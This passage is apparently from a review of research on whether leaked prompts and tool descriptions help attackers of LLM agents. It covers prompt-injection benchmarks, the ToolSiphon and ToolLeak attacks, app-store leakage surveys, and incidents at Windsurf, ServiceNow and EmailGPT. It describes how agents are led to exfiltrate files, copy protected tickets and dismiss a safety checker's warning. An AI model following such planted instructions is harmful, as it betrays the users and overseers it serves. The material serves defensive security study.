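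$$\frac{45.8 - 23.2}{46.1 - 23.2} \approx 0.99$$

A defender might be able to exploit this by putting a false name in the system prompt for attackers to find. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test this defense, which would fail against an attacker who used the neutral message.

Names are also a very small part of what an agent can disclose. Debenedetti and colleagues did not vary knowledge of the tools, although their benchmark would allow it. The benchmark lists the exact sequence of tool calls that would achieve each attacker's goal, and the researchers suggest these sequences could help in designing stronger attacks. Someone could run the same 629 cases with and without those tool names in the planted message, which would probably be enough to detect an uplift of eight points or more.

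The neutral attacker already knew more than a real outsider would, because the researchers used the correct solution to each user task to place the malicious text where the agent would read it. All the success rates in the table include that advantage, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. It may have helped a lot, since an instruction in a document that the agent never opens has no effect.

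Other results from the same benchmark suggest that knowing enough to copy the agent might matter more than knowing names. The researchers tried four wordings of the planted message. Counting a case as a success if any of the four worked raised the success rate by another 10% over the best single wording. An attacker with a perfect copy of the agent could rehearse on it to find the right wording for each case, then achieve that combined rate with a single live attempt per case. A leaked prompt makes a better copy possible, so the gain from rehearsal could be several times the gain from names. The experiment probably understates what a determined attacker could gain, because it tried only four wordings.

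Planted instructions worked best near the end of a tool's output, with an average success rate of up to 70%. If the bank's `lookup_account` lists the newest transactions last, an attacker who knows this could send the payment shortly before the customer is likely to open the chat. However, attackers often can't choose the position. An ordinary customer could also probably learn the order by asking to see recent transactions.

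### Knowing what an agent will refuse

What an attacker asks for can matter far more than any name. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) adapted AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks so that the planted message told the agent to email the user's private details to the attacker. Most of the six models leaked some of these details in around 20% of cases.

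The averages combine requests with very different success rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 93% of the time when the message asked for details other than the password, but never when it asked only for the password. Llama 4 was the only model that complied with password-only requests. Success rates rose again when the message asked for the password together with other details, mainly because the models handed over the other details. In one such test, only two models leaked the password, one in three of the 16 tasks and the other in two.

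Someone who knew that a request for the password would fail could ask for the balance and address instead. This suggests that refusal rules could be among the more useful parts of a leaked prompt, but it doesn't measure uplift, because the two attackers would end up with different things. However, Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the refusals to the models' safety training, which an attacker can learn about by experimenting with the same model elsewhere, without seeing the bank's prompt.

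### Knowing the agent's other tools

*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains the experiment closest to the fair test. Its attack, ToolSiphon, tries to copy the documents or records behind one of an agent's tools by asking ordinary questions and collecting the answers. It can retrieve only what the user is permitted to see, but many agents give every user access to the same collection.

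Suppose the bank gives its agent two search tools, one for internal guidance on disputed charges and one for public help pages. A fraudster who wants to copy the internal guidance asks detailed questions, but the agent may search the public pages instead. Even when it searches the internal guidance, it may shorten a long question to "disputed charge" and retrieve the same few records each time.

ToolSiphon handles the first problem by comparing tool descriptions. It splits the target tool's description into phrases and gives each phrase $c$ a score:

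$$m(c) = \text{sim}(c, d^*) - \max_{g} \text{sim}(c, g)$$

Here $d^*$ is the target tool's description, $g$ is any phrase from the description of a similar tool, and $\text{sim}$ measures similarity of meaning. In an invented example, "refund policy" might have a similarity of 0.8 to the internal guidance tool and 0.75 to the public help tool, so it scores 0.05. "Evidence needed to reverse a charge" might have similarities of 0.7 and 0.3, so it scores 0.4. ToolSiphon builds its questions around the highest-scoring phrases because they are most likely to make the agent choose the target tool.

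To address the second problem, the attack takes specific items, such as names and identifiers, from earlier answers and puts them into the next question. An exact term is more likely than a long description to be kept when the agent turns the question into a search. This part of the attack uses only the agent's own answers.

Zang and colleagues ran ToolSiphon with two levels of attacker knowledge. In the first setting, the attacker had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, without their names or parameters. In the second, a language model invented five plausible tools to compare with the target. Everything else was the same, including the limit of 200 questions, so the invented tools served the same purpose as the false prompt in the fair test. The agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and had ten tools, two of which resembled the target. The researchers averaged the results over six collections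 of 200 records each.

| Measure | Real descriptions | Invented descriptions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records recovered by ToolSiphon | 74.3% | 66.3% | 8.0 |
| Similarity of wording | 83.2% | 76.7% | 6.5 |
| Overall reconstruction score | 76.0% | 69.5% | 6.5 |
| Records recovered by an adapted earlier attack | 47.0% | 42.2% | 4.8 |

Having the real descriptions got the attacker 16 more records out of 200, an increase of eight percentage points. The earlier attack also did better when the researchers gave it the same information. The information still made a difference after 200 questions, whereas in the simple guessing calculation a secret tool name made almost no difference after 200 attempts. The information helps with every question because the attacker has to keep steering the agent to the right tool.

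The choice of method mattered more. With invented descriptions, ToolSiphon still recovered 19 points more than the earlier attack did with real ones. Tests on three of the six collections (health, email and law) separate the effect of comparing tools from the effect of having the real descriptions:

| Version of ToolSiphon | Records recovered | Overall reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with other tools | 57% | 38% |
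| Comparison with invented tools | 66% | 68% |
| Comparison with real tools | 72% | 75% |

Comparing tools raised the reconstruction score by 37 points, and about 30 of those points didn't require any real descriptions. A language model can guess the neighbouring tools well enough because agents built for the same purpose tend to have similar tools. The share of records recovered ranged from 62% to 67% depending on which of five models invented the tools, so real descriptions added about five points over the best guesses on these collections.

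The information might help an attacker more if the agent is unusual and its tools are hard for a model to guess, or if it has many overlapping tools. The researchers varied the number of similar tools and found that extraction was generally harder with more of them.

### Knowing the target tool

Both of ToolSiphon's attackers already knew roughly what the target tool did. Zang and colleagues justify this by noting that companies often advertise such capabilities. The eight-point uplift therefore leaves out the benefit of learning that a particular tool exists, which may be the most valuable disclosure. A fraudster who had never heard of the bank's internal guidance would be less likely to try to copy it, although the agent's answers might reveal that it exists.

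Another test gives some idea of how much the target's description matters. The researchers damaged the descriptions by shortening them to a sentence or a phrase, or by deleting or randomly replacing 30% of the words. When the attacker relied on invented tools, they damaged only the target's description. The worst damage reduced the share of records recovered by 13 percentage points, more than the attacker gained from real descriptions of all the other tools. When the attacker had real descriptions of the other tools, the researchers damaged those too, and the share fell by about 19 points.

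As with the wrong names in AgentDojo, bad information hurt the attacker more than good information helped. Extraction often produces partly invented text, so an attacker who built questions around the false responsibilities that ExtraHerO attributed to the inventory agent, for example, might do worse than one who had extracted nothing. The damaged descriptions are only a rough guide to this effect, because a sensible attacker would notice a description full of random words and write a better one.

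Neither attacker had exact tool names or parameters, so these tests don't measure how much those details help. They might matter more for tools with strict interfaces. When the researchers required five arguments or enforced strict types, the share of records recovered fell by about seven percentage points. An attacker who knew the required format could put the right values in each question and perhaps recover some of the records otherwise missed.

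ToolSiphon also measures only one kind of later attack, copying a collection, which takes many innocent-looking questions. Misusing `issue_refund` may take a single request that the agent ought to refuse. Information that helps an attacker choose between search tools may do little to overcome that refusal.

### Using recovered prompts to hijack coding agents

*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes the most elaborate use of disclosed prompts. It is a revised and retitled version of the study that examined Cline's `requires_approval` parameter. Xie, Luo and colleagues first recovered the prompts of Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae, then used those prompts to take control of the agents' tools.

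The first phase used ToolLeak, which hides the request for the system prompt in a tool's parameters. An attacker can do this on their own computer, because every user of a given version gets largely the same prompt. In simulated agents whose prompts the researchers knew, ToolLeak's output had an average similarity to the original of between 0.89 and 0.96. No other method scored above 0.70.

The results for the real products are harder to interpret. The researchers had no original prompts, so they combined the sentences that all the methods had recovered and calculated each method's share:

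$$\text{pseudo-recall} = \frac{\text{sentences recovered by this method}}{\text{sentences recovered by any method}}$$

ToolLeak had the highest score on 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model, often a perfect 1.00. The researchers checked the text by hand and found that it looked like genuine instructions, so the leaks were probably real. But the score doesn't show how complete they were, because ToolLeak would score 1.00 even if it recovered only five sentences of a long prompt, as long as every other method recovered none.

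In the second phase, the victim had installed a malicious tool. Its description led the agent to call it during an ordinary task, and its output then caused the agent to run a command the attacker had chosen. The researchers used the recovered prompts to identify the tool each agent used to run commands, copy the agent's formatting and avoid wording the agent would refuse.

On the older releases, the attack worked at least some of the time on all 25 combinations, with an average success rate of 73%. Three attacks adapted from published benchmarks, including AgentDojo, almost never worked in the tests that included them.

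These comparisons don't show that the recovered prompts made the attacks more successful. The benchmark attacks used different wording, and the researchers put them only in the tool's description. A fourth attack kept the content of the two-part attack but put all of it in the description. Its success rate averaged 10% on the older releases, and it failed completely on 18 of the 25 combinations. So most of the advantage came from delivering instructions through the tool's output, which an attacker can do without seeing the agent's prompt.

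Xie and colleagues don't report a comparison run of the second phase without the results of the first. They could have used the same two-part attack but plainly described what the attacker wanted and let the agent pick its own command tool. All six agents have such a tool and normally run commands as part of their work, so the plain version might have worked nearly as well. The researchers also write that all six attacks share one template, and that the changes for each agent were mostly to the tool's name, some phrasing and minor formatting. Even these small changes could matter if the phrasing avoided a refusal.

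Five combinations look at first like the missing comparison, because no method recovered any of the prompt from them but the second phase still worked:

| Agent and model | Success rate of the second phase |
|---|---|
| Cursor with GPT-5 | 90% |
| Trae with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% |
| Windsurf with GPT-5 | 50% |
| Copilot with GPT-5 | 40% |
| Trae with GPT-5 | 20% |

Xie and colleagues describe extracting the prompt as a prerequisite for their attack on Cursor with GPT-5, even though they recovered nothing from that combination. They probably used a prompt recovered from Cursor while it was running another model. If so, these five results show that a model's refusal to disclose a prompt gives little protection when users can switch the same agent to a model that leaks it, but they don't show that the attack works without the prompt.

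The prompts were also available without ToolLeak. The researchers took those for the simulated agents from a public collection of leaked prompts, so an attacker could have downloaded similar material. The experiment can't show how much protection a vendor would gain by keeping a future prompt secret, which is the practical question for these products.

Leaked prompts might help an attacker choose whom to attack, a benefit that success rates on a single target don't measure. The recovered prompts for Trae and Cline had explicit rules restricting commands, while Cursor's had no comparable rule. Xie and colleagues think this explains why the attack worked less often on Trae and Cline. With GPT-5, it succeeded in 20% of attempts on each of them and 90% on Cursor. With several other models, though, Cline was about as vulnerable as Cursor. If the explanation is right, an attacker who had read all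 three prompts could save effort by targeting Cursor users.

### When the agent's design changes

Xie and colleagues repeated the second phase on newer releases of most of the agents. Some of these tests used the same models as before, so they show how much the agent's software mattered:

| Agent | Model | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 10% |
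| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 0% |
| Windsurf | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 50% |
| Windsurf | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 90% |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers attribute the falls to a change in how Cursor and Claude Code present tools. The newer releases initially show the model only each tool's name, so the model no longer sees the malicious description and the attack can't start. With ten attempts per combination, the experiment is too small to detect a modest change, but falls of 60 to 90 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

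Outdated details may also have contributed to the fall by weakening the attacks. The extraction results cover only the older releases, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers updated their attacks with details from the newer prompts. However, this is unlikely to account for most of the fall, because the attacks on Windsurf and Cline kept working after those agents had also changed versions.

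Newer models also helped. The attack failed completely against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in every agent the researchers tested with them, but it worked every time on Cline, Windsurf and Trae running Gemini 3.1 Pro. A vendor that lets users choose the model therefore can't rely on the model alone to stop the attack.

### Knowing the defence

A leaked prompt or tool description can also reveal how an agent defends itself. Knowing how a defence works shouldn't normally help an attacker more than removing it would, so the effect of the defence is a rough upper limit on how much the information helps.

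Zang and colleagues tested ToolSiphon against a filter that blocked words associated with extraction, such as "copy" and "repeat". The share of records recovered fell from 82% to 77% for the health collection and from 59% to 58% for the email collection. An attacker who read the list of blocked words could therefore have recovered at most about five percentage points more of the health records and one point more of the emails. ToolSiphon sends ordinary questions that rarely need the blocked words, so keeping the list secret would help the defender very little.

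An instruction in the system prompt to reject extraction attempts worked better. The table gives the share of records recovered by attackers with real and invented descriptions of the other tools:

| Collection | No defence, real | No defence, invented | Instruction, real | Instruction, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 82% | 74% | 58% | 52% |
| Email | 59% | 54% | 42% | 38% |
| Law | 74% | 69% | 63% | 59% |

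The instruction reduced recovery by 11 to 24 points for the attacker with real tool descriptions, so knowing its exact wording might help an attacker regain up to that much. The experiment doesn't show how much an attacker could regain. The benefit of having the tool descriptions changed little, at five to eight points without the instruction and four to six with it.

AgentDojo's tool filter shows how knowledge of an agent's tools could help an attacker choose a target. Before reading any outside data, the model lists the tools that the user's task requires, and the harness disables the rest. The filter reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. If all the successes came from those cases, the attack still worked in about 44% of them, close to its success rate with no defence.

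An attacker who knew about the filter could concentrate on such cases. With the bank's agent, he would plant the instruction where the agent would read it while handling a refund, because `issue_refund` would then be available. The filter would still block most of his options, whether or not he knew about it. Debenedetti and colleagues also suggest that an attacker might tell the agent to wait for a later task that uses the tools the attack needs. They couldn't test this because their benchmark gave the agent only one task at a time.

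Sometimes an attack defeats a defence without being designed to. In the older release of Claude Code, a smaller model checked each command before it ran. In one of Xie and colleagues' case studies, this checker correctly flagged the malicious command as unsafe. The harness passed the warning to the main model as advice, and the main model dismissed it as a false alarm because the malicious tool had repeatedly described the command as safe. Knowing about the checker would have helped the attacker little, since general reassurance was enough to make the main model ignore the warning. If the harness had treated the warning as final, the command would not have run.

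The attacker's knowledge may matter more against scanners that inspect tools for suspicious behaviour. Two of these scanners flagged the malicious tool for all six coding agents, but Xie and colleagues had not tried to disguise it. They leave open whether a tool adapted to the scanners would get past them. An attacker could probably adapt the tool in private by running a publicly available scanner on successive drafts until one raised no alarm.

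## Surveys of deployed applications

Most agents in the experiments on follow-on attacks ran on the researchers' own computers or in simulations. In surveys, researchers instead query applications that other people have published, which run with whatever instructions and tools their developers chose. Surveys give the best evidence of how common disclosure is, but weaker evidence of exactly what leaked, because the researchers seldom have the original prompts.

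### Leakage on six platforms

For a survey published in June 2026, Yang and colleagues sampled 200 applications from each of six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. Developers use these platforms to publish applications without running a model themselves. The researchers stratified each sample by popularity, function and category.

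An automated client sent every application a set of known extraction queries, ten times each, because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. When the researchers could reach an application's developer, they asked whether the output matched the system prompt. Otherwise, they required a query to produce consistent content in at least seven of its ten runs. Two researchers then read the logs separately, and both had to agree that the prompt had leaked.

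Between 81% and 93.5% of applications leaked, depending on the platform. The counts for the six platforms add up to 1,064 of 1,200 applications, or 88.7%. Yang and colleagues replaced the platforms' names with letters in the results, so readers can't tell which platform's applications leaked least.

The seven-in-ten rule probably misses some leaks. If a query extracts an application's prompt half the time, an attacker who sends it ten times is almost certain to succeed at least once, but has only a 17% chance of getting the seven or more successes needed for the application to be counted.

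The rule could also count some leaks that never happened because, as with JustAsk's consistency score, agreement doesn't prove accuracy. Developers could confirm whether the leaks were real, but the researchers contacted only 368 developers. Even if all 368 had confirmed a leak, the other 696 cases would still depend on consistency and two reviewers' judgement.

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions against disclosure, some of which described the prompt as confidential. Taken alone, this figure doesn't show how much such instructions help, because nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had them too. It does set a limit, though. About 553 applications leaked despite an instruction. If all 136 of the others also had one, then the share of protected applications that leaked was

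$$\frac{553}{553 + 136} \approx 80\%$$

At least four in five applications with a confidentiality instruction leaked anyway, assuming the researchers classified the cases correctly. The share was higher if fewer applications had such an instruction.

### What the leaked prompts contained

Yang and colleagues sorted the contents of the prompts from the 1,064 applications with confirmed leaks, so the percentages below are shares of that group, not of all 1,200. The counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

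| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Functional logic (the task and its rules) | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow and tool information | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge-base content | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal defence rules | 0.8% | 9 |

The rarer kinds appear in at most about 15% of the leaks, and in fewer if some prompts contain more than one of them. At least 85% of the leaking applications therefore revealed nothing on the list except their functional logic.

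Leakage was very common, but it seldom exposed anything an attacker could use immediately. The most likely exceptions are the 17 applications with access secrets. Even some of these may not have contained a working credential, because the category also covers private API addresses and system identifiers, which might be useless without a password. The developer of the travel-planning application cancelled its exposed mapping key after hearing from the researchers.

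Because secrets are rare, an attacker who wants the bank's email key probably won't find it in the prompt. But one who will take anybody's key can use software to query applications across the platforms with little effort, and at the survey's rate would find an access secret in about one of every 70.

Functional logic is also a broad category. It would include both an instruction to be polite and the bank's $50 refund limit, but only the limit would help a fraudster. Yang and colleagues did not grade functional logic by its value to an attacker, so the remaining 85% of leaks were not necessarily harmless. A model could also invent functional logic more easily than details in the other categories. It is unlikely to guess a developer's home address, for example.

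Many of the developers who replied were surprised that users could read the prompt. Some then removed personal details or revoked credentials. These fixes work even if the application keeps leaking its prompt, because the next attacker finds less in it.

### Surveys of custom GPTs

Researchers have studied OpenAI's platform the most. Its custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can configure with instructions, uploaded files and tools. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) reported that most of the GPTs tested exposed their instructions and files.

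Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, tried to extract the configurations of the 10,000 most popular GPTs, of which 7,706 were still public. A direct request worked on 87.4%. Repeating the request and then asking in several languages how to build an identical GPT raised the total only to 89.8%.

The same researchers had less success with other parts of the configuration. They obtained file names from 88% of the GPTs with uploaded files but file contents from only 12.7%. They attribute the low rate for contents to problems in the platform's backend. They obtained details of external APIs from 81 of the 202 GPTs that used them.

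*When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) finds that some of the ways the files leak don't depend on the model's answers. For example, the platform's metadata can reveal a file's type. The study also warns that some of the leaked data may contain text that the model invented.

The most widely repeated figure for system prompt leakage, 92.2%, comes from the abstract of *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025), which describes an analysis of 14,904 GPTs. The paper's counts by category add up to 4,318 leaks among about 4,648 GPTs, a rate of 92.9%, which also appears in the body of the paper. These results don't support the interpretation by Serpa and colleagues and others that 92.2% of all 14,904 GPTs leaked their system prompts.

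The difference in numbers comes from two categories, "Other" and "None", which contained most of the sample. The researchers tested only 200 GPTs from each. Those GPTs leaked about as often as the rest, so including all of them would probably have barely changed the overall rate. The headline overstates the number of GPTs tested by a factor of about three, but not the leakage rate.

The scoring by Ogundoyin and colleagues is a bigger weakness. They sent the GPTs a single extraction prompt, marked each one as vulnerable or not, and describe no comparison of the answers with real system prompts. The GPTs also all dated from November 2023 to January 2024.

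The researchers sent the same prompt to eight of OpenAI's ordinary models, none of which leaked, and concluded that ordinary models are generally more secure than custom GPTs. The comparison is unfair for leakage. The prompt asked for the text after a particular opening phrase, which OpenAI's builder puts at the start of a custom GPT's instructions. An ordinary ChatGPT session may not contain that phrase, so the model might have had nothing matching the request.

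### Leaked tools and misused tools

*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) tested fewer applications but examined their tools more closely. It covered 96 GPTs, the top-ranked in each category of the store. A basic request extracted the instructions of 77 of them (80.2%).

The researchers then tried 12 known attack techniques on the 19 GPTs that had resisted. Older techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, failed every time. Encoding the request in hexadecimal worked on 12 of the 19, and putting the request after many examples of an assistant complying worked on 16. In total, at least 93 of the 96 GPTs leaked to at least one technique.

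| Study | Applications tested | Share that leaked | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7,706 | 89.8% | No check against originals described |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | About 4,648 | 92.9% | No check against originals described |
| Wu and colleagues | 96 | 80.2% at first, at least 97% in the end | Repeated the attack on copies with known prompts |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 | 88.7% | Asked developers, or used consistency and two reviewers |

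The studies agree closely on overall leakage rates but differ on how often tool information leaks. Wu and colleagues got GPTs to describe their tools and files in every attempt, covering 40 custom tools, including their functions and parameters, and 24 files. Yang and colleagues found workflow and tool information in only 5.1% of leaking applications.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Yang and colleagues looked for tool information in the system prompts that leaked, and many of their applications may have had no tools to mention. Wu and colleagues already knew which GPTs had tools and asked about those tools directly. The model has each tool's description in its context even if the developer's instructions never mention the tool. The 5.1% figure therefore probably understates how many applications would describe their tools to someone who asked.

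To check that the answers were accurate, Wu and colleagues rebuilt some of the GPTs from the leaked information, attacked these copies, and compared the output with the text they had put in. They report that the attacks recovered this text accurately, though they give no score. This is good evidence that the method works, but it can't confirm each of the original extractions. A researcher could estimate how often surveys count invented text as leaked by publishing new applications with known prompts on all six of Yang and colleagues' platforms and attacking them.

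Wu and colleagues also used the copies to test a defence, adding instructions that listed common attacks and supplied a decoy answer. Prompt extraction fell from 96.3% to zero, a much better result than Yang and colleagues' 52% figure would suggest. However, like Zheng and colleagues' attack-aware instruction, the defence listed techniques that the researchers then used to test it. They did not test its effect on ordinary users, leaving that for later work.

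The researchers separately tested tool misuse by trying to make GPTs break OpenAI's usage rules with three built-in tools, for instance by generating a violent image or listing the system's root files. Each test allowed three attempts and counted as a success if any worked. Direct requests succeeded in 62 of 153 tests, or 41%. The rate rose to 92% when the instruction was in another application's window and to 95% when it was in an uploaded document.

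Those last two figures are weak evidence about attacks on an unsuspecting user, because the researchers told each GPT to follow the instructions in the window or document. A user who only asked for a summary of the document might be much safer.

The study also does not show that leakage led to misuse. OpenAI advertises the image generator, code tool and web browser as standard features, so people can learn that they exist without extracting a prompt. The study did not include attacks on the 40 custom tools, where leaked names and parameters might have helped, so it does not measure how much leakage helps attackers.

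### Public collections of extracted prompts

Attackers can skip extraction for some well-known products because the system prompts are already public. Serpa and colleagues describe collections on GitHub that contain the system prompts of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products, along with details of how their tools connect. Users have starred, or bookmarked, these collections more than 137,000 times.

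Stars measure interest in the text, not its accuracy. Strangers extracted these prompts, and Serpa and colleagues don't explain how anyone verified them. Outsiders can check some entries, as Zheng and colleagues did, against open-source code, installed files or published prompts. If a prompt exists only on the vendor's servers, they have to rely on agreement between independent extractions.

Agreement between separate extractions is more convincing for these entries than for the short, general answers in the JustAsk experiment. If several people in separate sessions obtain the same thousands of words, with the same unusual parameter names, the model probably copied them from its context. An accurate entry can still go out of date, because vendors revise their prompts and may rename or remove a tool.

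Researchers use the collections too. Yang and colleagues took their extraction queries from two public collections, so these sites spread extraction methods as well as extracted prompts. The researchers also based two of the agents for their AREA case study on collected GPT prompts. Errors in a collected prompt don't invalidate such an experiment, because the collected text becomes the test agent's real prompt.

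### Missing applications and untested consequences

App stores are a poor place to find agents like the bank's. Yang and colleagues describe the applications on GPT Store and Poe as mainly prompts around a model. The other four platforms in their survey support tools and workflows, but the survey doesn't report how leakage differed between applications with and without them. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that only 2.6% of the popular GPTs they examined used an external API. In a later study by Wu and colleagues, about a third of the top-ranked GPTs used custom tools.

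These samples would not include a company's internal agent, or one that customers can reach only after logging in. The developers of such an agent might take more care over its prompt than a hobbyist would, but a leak could also expose more valuable tools. There is less evidence about commercial products outside the stores, and it is older. Serpa and colleagues recount a 2023 attack called HouYi, which worked on 31 of 36 commercial applications, in some cases by stealing their prompts. Ten vendors confirmed the problem, so this result is better verified than those of most store surveys.

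None of the surveys traced a leak to a stolen record or a misused custom tool. Wu and colleagues came closest by rebuilding GPTs from leaked prompts and tool descriptions, which shows that a competitor could copy at least part of an application. Zhang and colleagues found more than 705 GPTs with nearly identical names and descriptions and saw this as a sign of plagiarism. But names and descriptions are public, so a plagiarist could have copied them without extracting anything.

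Researchers have good reason not to exploit the leaks they find, because using a stranger's key or triggering a real refund would harm the people whose applications they are testing. With the owners' permission, researchers could go further, for instance by trying the leaked tool descriptions on a copy of each application with dummy accounts.

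## Reported incidents and vulnerabilities

Security researchers exploit what they learn about commercial agents, usually on their own machines and test accounts. Unlike the surveys, their reports describe complete attacks on real products. But the reports rarely include a comparison with an attacker who knew less, so they can show that a disclosure was useful without showing how much it raised the chance of success. Judging a case requires knowing what the agent or its vendor disclosed, what the attacker then exploited, whether the exploit needed the disclosure, and what fixed the problem.

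### Windsurf's URL-reading tool

Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in coding agent. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* describes how a researcher first read the agent's system prompt, which was already public, to look for tools that a prompt injection could misuse. The researcher found `read_url_content`, which opens web pages and ran without asking the user for approval. Such a tool can also leak data by including it in the URLs it requests.

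The researcher planted instructions in a source code file. When a developer asked the agent to analyse the file, the agent read the project's `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and used its URL-reading tool to send the contents to an outside server as part of a web address. A second version worked without that tool by putting the stolen data in the address of an image, which the editor then loaded.

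Yang and colleagues cite this case as evidence that leaked prompts can enable severe attacks. The original post supports the weaker claim that one researcher learned from the prompt where to look. Two security companies soon reported similar thefts, Tenable in *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) and HiddenLayer in an advisory (2025).

| Reported by | Date reported to Windsurf | Where the instructions were | Response before publication |
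|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace The Red | 30 May 2025 | A source code file | Acknowledged the report, then did not answer questions |
| Tenable | 15 July 2025 | A file name that directed the agent to the file's contents | Said it was thinking through a solution |
| HiddenLayer | 1 August 2025 | A project's README file | None |

Tenable exploited the same tool but does not mention the system prompt. Its researchers may have read the prompt, but their planted text called the tool "Read Page" instead of using its internal name, so the attack did not need the exact name. Anyone can find out that Windsurf opens web pages by asking it to open one.

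The prompt may have been more useful for finding a less obvious tool. In a second post, Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, the researcher describes noticing a `create_memory` tool in the prompt and wondering whether it needed approval. It did not, so an attacker could store instructions that would affect the agent in later conversations.

Keeping the prompt secret would not have fixed these flaws. Embrace The Red and Tenable both recommended that Windsurf ask the user before opening untrusted addresses, but neither could report a fix when they published. Windsurf told Tenable that an existing dialog, which asks whether the user trusts a folder's authors, partly mitigated the problem. A user who answers no loses the AI chat. Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks*, which cites a vulnerability with a 2026 identifier, still describes the URL-reading tool as needing no approval.

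A vendor can also restrict which addresses an agent can open. Willison writes in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Anthropic designed a similar tool in Claude to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. Ordinary software enforces this rule, so even an attacker who knows it can't get the agent to open a new address with stolen text attached. Another researcher, Ayush Paul, nevertheless found a loophole in what the tool allowed.

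Google based its Antigravity editor on Windsurf, and daily.dev's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* summarises a researcher's finding that Antigravity still had flaws already reported in Windsurf. The published Windsurf reports therefore disclosed attacks that an attacker could have tried on Antigravity without seeing either product's system prompt.

### An email assistant in 2024

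Yang and colleagues' other example is CVE-2024-5184, a publicly catalogued vulnerability in EmailGPT, a browser extension that used OpenAI's models to help people write emails in Gmail. Alshehri (2024) reported in *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory* that anyone with access to the service could use direct prompt injection to make it reveal its system prompts or carry out unrelated requests.

The attack in this case leaked the prompt, but Alshehri does not describe a later attack that used it. The other harms he lists are denial of service and financial loss, the latter because the service paid the model provider for each request. An attacker can cause both by sending many requests, with or without the prompt. The advisory links to the project's GitHub repository, so people may have been able to read the hard-coded prompts there.

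The developers did not reply to three attempts to contact them between February and May 2024, and Alshehri advised users to remove the software. SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-5184* lists no patch. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), includes an assessment of exploitation as "none" by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA made it one day after the advisory came out, so it does not show whether the vulnerability was exploited later.

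### ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow sells software for managing support tickets and other internal company work. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share tasks. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed how someone with very limited access could exploit this.

Costello created a user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's. In the description of a new ticket, this user planted an instruction to copy in the text of another ticket, and to look for other agents if the one reading the ticket couldn't do it alone. An administrator then used an agent that read and categorised tickets. The platform found a second agent that could edit records, and that agent made the copy. Both agents ran with the administrator's permissions, so they could open the protected ticket. The low-privileged user then read the protected ticket's contents in their own ticket.

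ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello used the same method to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send records out by email.

The attack relied on the agents' knowledge of one another, which the platform supplied by design. The planted text did not name the second agent. The attacker needed only the number of a ticket worth reading, and the two tickets in the test had consecutive numbers. Keeping the architecture secret from outsiders would have made little difference, as in the experiments on trust between agents.

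Three default settings made the attack possible. The standard models supported discovery, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team, and the platform marked each newly published agent as discoverable. When Costello reported the attack, ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk. According to The Hacker News (2025), Costello also said the behaviour was expected under those settings and wasn't a bug in the AI.

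In AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, Costello argues that companies should have to switch discovery on themselves. By then ServiceNow had also emailed customers about the risk, but it had left discovery on by default. ServiceNow did quickly fix another of AppOmni's findings, a flaw called BodySnatcher that let an attacker impersonate a user by knowing only the user's email address.

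ServiceNow's reply is easier to defend for discovery than for the way permissions worked. A company might well want a ticket agent to call on a record-editing agent, but it is unlikely to want a stranger directing both through a ticket, with an administrator's access.

Customers had to fix this themselves. AppOmni recommends that a person approve any action that changes records or sends email. It also recommends monitoring, for which it sells a product, and dividing agents into small teams so that an agent that reads tickets can't reach one that edits records. Dividing the agents doesn't stop the injection, but it limits what the injected instruction can do, even if the attacker has a complete map of the agents.

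### OpenClaw's public prompt and private files

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source assistant that became very popular in early 2026. People run it on their own computers and connect it to their email, calendars and messaging apps. The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door* reports a security scan by the developer Lucas Valbuena. When the agent ran on Gemini 3 Pro, 84% of extraction attempts and 91% of injection attempts succeeded, and it revealed its full system prompt on the first try.

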